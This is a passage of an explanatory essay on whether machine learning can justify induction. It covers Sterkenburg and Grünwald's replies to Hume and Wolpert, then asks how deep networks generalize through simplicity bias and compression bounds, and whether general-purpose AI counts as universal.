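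Simplicity cannot be the only aim, because the simplest class contains one classifier and leaves nothing to learn. In his 2026 paper, Sterkenburg therefore defends structural risk minimization, in which the user arranges classes in a sequence and the method adds a capacity penalty to the training error. In his example of 100 nested classes with dimensions from 1 to 100, preferring simple classes can improve the guarantee much more than it can worsen it, compared with empirical risk minimization on the largest class. If the 25th class already contains the best classifier, the error term in the guarantee is a little over half as large. If only the 100th class contains it, the term is about 2 per cent larger.

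The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity are only a substitute for facts about the domain. Sterkenburg answers that a strategy can be clever even if the domain is not simple, and the figures support him. But the user still has to arrange the classes, and Sterkenburg accepts that the theory cannot justify one arrangement over another. He also has no proof that every method with such guarantees must trade fit for simplicity. Low capacity is not necessary for success either, since large neural networks often predict well without it.

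### Justifying the model class

All these guarantees compare the learner with the best classifier in its class. If the class is poor, even its best classifier may be useless. People choose a class using what they know about the domain, but they learned this from earlier inferences, which also relied on assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this leads back to Hume. In their view, the question of whether the conclusions of machine learning are ultimately justified is just the original problem of induction.

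Sterkenburg and Grünwald do find some help in a local view of induction. Elliott Sober argues that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that there is one assumption they all need. The second does not follow from the first, just as everyone's having a mother does not mean that someone is everyone's mother. The mango buyer has to show only that colour and softness are related to taste, not that nature is uniform. Samir Okasha similarly denies that there are universal rules for getting from data to beliefs. He accepts Bayesian updating because its result also depends on a prior. Norton rejects all formal rules of induction, including Bayesian updating. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep the rules and let the user supply the local assumptions as a model class.

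The local view replaces Hume's circle with a regress. Okasha finds this less worrying than relying on one enormous, untestable assumption, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think that settles the matter. Local assumptions have a practical advantage because people can check them against other things they know. The buyer can ask a grower how mangoes ripen, for example, though a sceptic can then ask why anyone should trust the grower's experience.

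Their reply to Wolpert is therefore only partial. It ranks methods that use the same class, but not one class against another, such as straight lines against quadratic curves. The guarantee on the generalization gap helps a little, since a high training error suggests that the class is poor. But this check works only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

### Can past success justify induction?

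Gerhard Schurz has tried to solve Hume's problem without assuming anything about which patterns the world contains. His meta-inductivist relies mostly on whichever prediction methods in a pool have done best so far. Mathematical results on prediction with expert advice guarantee that, on any sequence, such a predictor does about as well on average in the long run as the best method in a finite pool. Schurz concludes that following past success is rational whatever the world is like, and that doing so favours ordinary induction because induction has the best record. In a 2020 article, Sterkenburg judged that this argument comes close to a justification of induction. But the argument needs the premise that induction has been more successful than its rivals, and it supports only sticking with induction for now.

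Wolpert replies that the meta-inductivist's expected error, averaged uniformly over all sequences, is 1/2, like that of every other method. Its advantage appears only when we compare methods on each sequence separately, where it is never far behind the best in the pool and may be far ahead of the others. He accepts that this advantage is real, but says that it is not a reason to prefer a method under the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory.

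Wolpert also rejects the claim in Sterkenburg's article that such a method is sure to be "successful, no matter the course of nature, if any method is". He says that every method does worse than guessing under some distributions, and that its reverse does better than guessing under those same distributions. This is a good objection if "any method" includes methods outside the pool. Adding the reverse method to the pool doesn't answer it, because the new meta-inductivist would have a reverse of its own. Meta-induction's guarantee is therefore relative to a pool that someone has to choose, much as the guarantee for empirical risk minimization is relative to a class.

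### Values in the design of algorithms

Since data alone never determine a conclusion, some philosophers, including Gabbrielle Johnson and Ravit Dotan, argue that moral and political values must help to fill the gap. In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg says he thinks this inference is too quick, because assumptions about the domain can also fill the gap, and people can adopt these because they believe them. A chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can infer the form of every sample of a salt from a single sample. Even if Hume's argument shows that such beliefs have no ultimate justification, it does not follow that moral or political values could provide one.

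Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that designers cannot avoid choices that go beyond the pursuit of truth or accuracy. Theorists assume independent draws from a single source partly because this simplifies the mathematics. When Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits in 1989, their training method needed a smooth measure of error, so they minimized squared error instead of the number of misread digits. They took their images from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and had to judge whether this handwriting was representative enough for their purpose.

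The acceptable level of error also depends on what people use a system for. Johnson gives the example of a program that recognizes human shapes, which can be less accurate if it switches on an office light than if it helps a self-driving car avoid collisions. The bound for empirical risk minimization weights all errors equally, so a designer cannot use it to decide which errors are worse or how many to accept.

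## Do deep learning and general-purpose AI escape the argument?

Large neural networks predict well without the low capacity that the classical guarantees require. A network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, and each setting of the weights gives one classifier. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on the training data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. Many networks have far more weights than training examples, so one would expect them to memorize the examples and do badly on new cases. One possible explanation for their success was that training reaches only a small, simple part of the model class.

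Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made this explanation hard to believe. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships, and trained the same networks on the correct labels and on random ones. One network had about 1.6 million weights. These are its results without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting:

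| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would label 10 per cent of new images correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels. If training could reach only a simple part of the class, the networks could not have fitted labels unrelated to the images.

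A classical guarantee depends only on the model class and the number of examples, so the same guarantee must hold for both rows of the table. With random labels, the generalization gap was about 90 percentage points. A guarantee loose enough to allow that gap cannot show that the network trained on correct labels will do better than guessing, although its gap was only about 14 points. The network's success also does not depend on trading fit for simplicity, as structural risk minimization does. Two standard techniques for preventing overfitting raised its accuracy on new images only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent.

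Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that classical generalization guarantees cannot apply to networks that fit noisy data perfectly. Suppose that 10 per cent of mangoes taste different from what their colour and softness suggest, for no discernible reason. Even the best possible classifier then errs on 10 per cent of new mangoes. A network that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of 0 and a true risk of at least 0.1, so its generalization gap is at least 0.1 however much data it has seen. A classical guarantee would require the gap to shrink towards zero as the data grow. Some of these networks still predict nearly as well as the noise allows, which is called benign interpolation.

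None of this refutes the classical theorems, because a learner without their guarantee can still do well on the sources it is applied to, though why it does so remains unexplained.

### Where the bias is

Benign interpolation also makes Sterkenburg's distinction between a method and its model class harder to draw. In the conclusion of their 2021 paper, Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that cleanly separating the two is "much more contentious" in deep learning. They had defended empirical risk minimization on the grounds that the user supplies the bias as a model class and the method finds nearly the best classifier in it. But a class that can fit almost any labels expresses almost no assumption, and the method cannot use training error to choose between classifiers that make no errors on the training data. The network's design, its initial weights and the training steps determine which of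 these classifiers the method returns.

Researchers disagree about which of these matters most. Zhang and colleagues point to the training steps, because in linear models stochastic gradient descent ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until a setting fit the training data, without using gradient descent. The resulting networks did about as well on new cases as trained ones, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the network's design. In either case, a fully specified training procedure resembles a data-only algorithm with a built-in bias, and the no-free-lunch results apply to it directly.

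### A preference for simple functions

The popular explanation of benign interpolation is that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data perfectly. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin proposes choosing the smoothest function that fits, and calls this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". His proposal would explain a pattern called double descent. As a model class grows, the error on new cases first falls, then rises until the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. A larger class contains every function in the smaller one and may also contain a smoother perfect fit, so enlarging the class helps if smoother functions predict better.

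Wilson shows that benign interpolation doesn't require a neural network. He fits a curve that may use powers of *x* up to the 150th, with a penalty that increases with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the result is a straight line, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the same method uses the higher powers and fits every point. Wilson calls this preference for lower powers a soft inductive bias, which corresponds to Mitchell's preference bias. He recommends that learners in general be built with soft biases rather than restrictions.

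In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation on a problem small enough to analyse closely. Their networks learned functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The researchers trained each network on the correct answers for 64 combinations and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set.

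To measure the bias before training, the researchers gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They counted a function as simple if the list of its 128 answers compressed well. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so nearly all functions are complex. But the probability of the network computing a particular function roughly halved with each extra bit. These effects cancelled out, so simple and complex functions had similar total probabilities.

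The researchers then weakened this bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this no longer offset the huge number of complex ones. After training, both versions fitted all 64 examples.

| Learner | Simple target function | Very complex target function |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the usual bias | Predicts well | Predicts badly |
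| Network with a weakened bias | Much worse | Predicts badly |
| Random choice among the functions that fit | No better than chance | No better than chance |

The three learners do equally badly when averaged over all target functions, as Wolpert's theorem implies. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of this study, reports a similar pattern for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The advantage of the more strongly biased networks on the digits shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the labels.

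This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias and saw the errors change. But wider initial weights also make a network behave chaotically, so the researchers may have changed more than the preference for simplicity. The preprint does not fully explain why networks generalize so well, and it suggests that systems such as GPT-4 probably owe much of their success to biases other than simplicity. The experiment shows that a preference for simple functions helps when the target is simple, but it cannot show that the targets people care about are simple.

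### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may favour simple functions, but say that nobody has explained why this should lead to good predictions. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a model class, and a theorem connects it to a small generalization gap for every source of data. In the new explanations, simplicity is a property of an individual function, and the researchers know of no comparable theorem. They think the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an established principle of method.

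The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it, as with Solomonoff's predictor. A function with small weights in one kind of network may need large weights in another. So the new explanations need a reason why functions that are simple in the particular language they use predict well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reject two kinds of theorem that might seem to fill the gap. The first kind gives bounds based on the size of a trained network's weights. Each bound is a guarantee for the whole class of networks whose weights are no larger than that, so it is still about a class. These bounds are also typically uninformative for networks that fit noisy data perfectly.

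The second kind, called PAC-Bayes compression bounds, does concern the individual function. In the simple version that Wilson gives, one fixes a code for describing functions before seeing the data. If the trained function takes *k* bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ training error + √((k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 0.08 if the function takes 1,000 bits, 0.26 if it takes 10,000 and 0.83 if it takes 100,000. Wilson reports that researchers used a refined bound of this kind to guarantee an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. Functions that fit random labels do not compress, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for them. Wilson concludes that the theory needed to explain deep learning has existed for decades.

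Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, and that this is an assumption about the learning problem. Wilson is right that the bound makes no such assumption and holds for every source. But it holds because there are few short descriptions, with at most 2^1000 of exactly 1,000 bits. A code that gave short descriptions to wildly irregular functions would provide the same guarantee for those functions. The proof relies on counting, much as it does for a small model class, and does not depend on whether people would find the functions simple. It also does not explain why real data allow a network to find a function that is both accurate and short to describe.

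The bound is less useful when the labels are noisy. Suppose a random 10 per cent of the labels in a yes-or-no problem are wrong. A function that matches every label must encode which ones are wrong, and this takes about 0.47 bits per example. The last term in the formula then stays at about 0.4 or above, however much data there is, even if the function errs on little more than 10 per cent of new cases. The formula can therefore explain why a compressible network does well on fairly clean data, but not why a perfect fit to noisy data does so little harm.

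### Why simple functions might predict well

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to justify the preference for simplicity, without endorsing any of them. One is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and he accepts that this principle has no ultimate justification. Sterkenburg and colleagues find it hard to believe the general claim that the world is simple. They add that one might take the success of machine learning as evidence for the claim, but that this would not explain the success.

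The second possibility is that people make the data simple by how they collect and organize them. For an image classifier, someone chose the categories, selected the photographs and cropped them to the same size, although nobody marked the patterns by hand and the classifier receives only the colour values of pixels. This explanation seems plausible for CIFAR-10 but less so for text from the internet, which developers collect in bulk with much less preparation.

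The third is to justify the bias separately for each domain. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that natural images have special statistical regularities, including power laws and correlations among many pixels at once, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. They leave open whether other kinds of data share these regularities. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias comes from the ReLU activation function, a standard component of networks. ReLU is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

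The local approach is the best supported, because researchers can measure the statistics of images, or replace a component and observe the effect. It also fits the view of induction that Sterkenburg and Grünwald favour. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues say, it is a retreat from the hope of a new general theory. It would replace one principle for all learning with many separate findings about which biases suit which data.

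### General is not the same as universal

A general system can work across very many tasks that people care about without being universal. To be universal in the sense that Sterkenburg's argument excludes, it would have to work wherever any method works. His results are about learning methods, so applying them to claims about general-purpose AI is an inference.

Putnam's construction shows how much the two ideas differ. A language model running on a computer is a computable predictor, at least if its weights and program are fixed, so there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that it never learns to predict but that another program predicts perfectly. But nobody needs to predict that sequence, and a model that fails on it can still do excellent work in chemistry or law.

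Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a single bias can serve a very wide range of tasks. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Almost all possible datasets are incompressible. The probability that a random string can be shortened by 100 bits or more is at most 2^(−99). Wolpert's uniform average therefore consists almost entirely of data from which nobody could learn anything. Real datasets compress well, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased toward compressible data.

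In one experiment they turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into an image with one pixel for each column. They then used these images to train networks designed for photographs. Such networks rely on neighbouring pixels being related, which was not true here, but the networks still predicted well. A compression bound accounted for most of their performance.

Another experiment tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. The formula (2 + *i*) × *i*, for instance, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and larger versions of the model assigned simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did. Even untrained GPT-2 models, whose weights were random, tended to produce repetitive sequences.

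Goldblum and colleagues also argue that people need not pick the right specialized method for each problem themselves, because a single system can contain many such methods and select among them automatically. If the system chooses among 100 million candidates by testing them on 20,000 examples, then with probability above 99 per cent, the chosen candidate's error rate on new cases will be less than 3.4 percentage points above its error rate in the test.

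Wilson sees the history of the field as further support. Researchers first designed features by hand, then built different kinds of network for images, text and tables, and later came to use one design, the transformer, for nearly everything. He cites a language model that was trained only to continue text but could forecast numerical time series about as well as models built for that purpose. He calls such systems "relatively universal" compared with other kinds of model.

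This case for broad learners is convincing, and it does not contradict Sterkenburg. Goldblum and colleagues think the no-free-lunch theorems should be left out of debates about model design, because the uniform average is so unlike the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also reject that average. Their weaker claim, that no data-only algorithm is universal, still holds for a learner that prefers compressible data. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg cites Goldblum's and Wilson's papers among recent works that connect deep learning with Solomonoff induction. His reply to the "gold standard" argument also applies here, because a real network does not inherit the universality of an uncomputable ideal.

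They still disagree about how much the shared bias explains. The evidence that real data are compressible comes from datasets that people thought worth collecting, so it may be weaker evidence about problems that nobody has yet turned into data. Goldblum and colleagues show that an image network can learn from tabular data, while Teney and colleagues show that the usual bias is not the best for such data. These results are compatible, because a bias may be good enough for many domains without being the best for each.

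Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text before it gets a particular task, makes the bias harder to see. Wilson says that transformers "learn to learn" at this stage, so part of the bias they bring to a new task comes from earlier data rather than from their designers. This can make a model far more versatile. But under the no-free-lunch results, pretraining and later learning together count as one procedure from data to predictions, and that procedure has its own bias.

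We can also infer little from Sterkenburg's argument about how AI compares with people. In 2026 Chen, Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. To refute them, one would have to show that people can do things that AI cannot, and the impossibility of a universal learner does not establish this. If a computer could in principle simulate human reasoning, Putnam's construction applies to people as well.

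The argument also does not limit how capable AI can become. For any finite list of tasks that computers can learn to do well, it allows a single system to do all of them well, and far better than any person. The list can grow without limit as developers build new systems. Each fixed system will still fail to learn some sequences that another program can learn, but the proof gives no reason to expect those sequences to matter to anyone.
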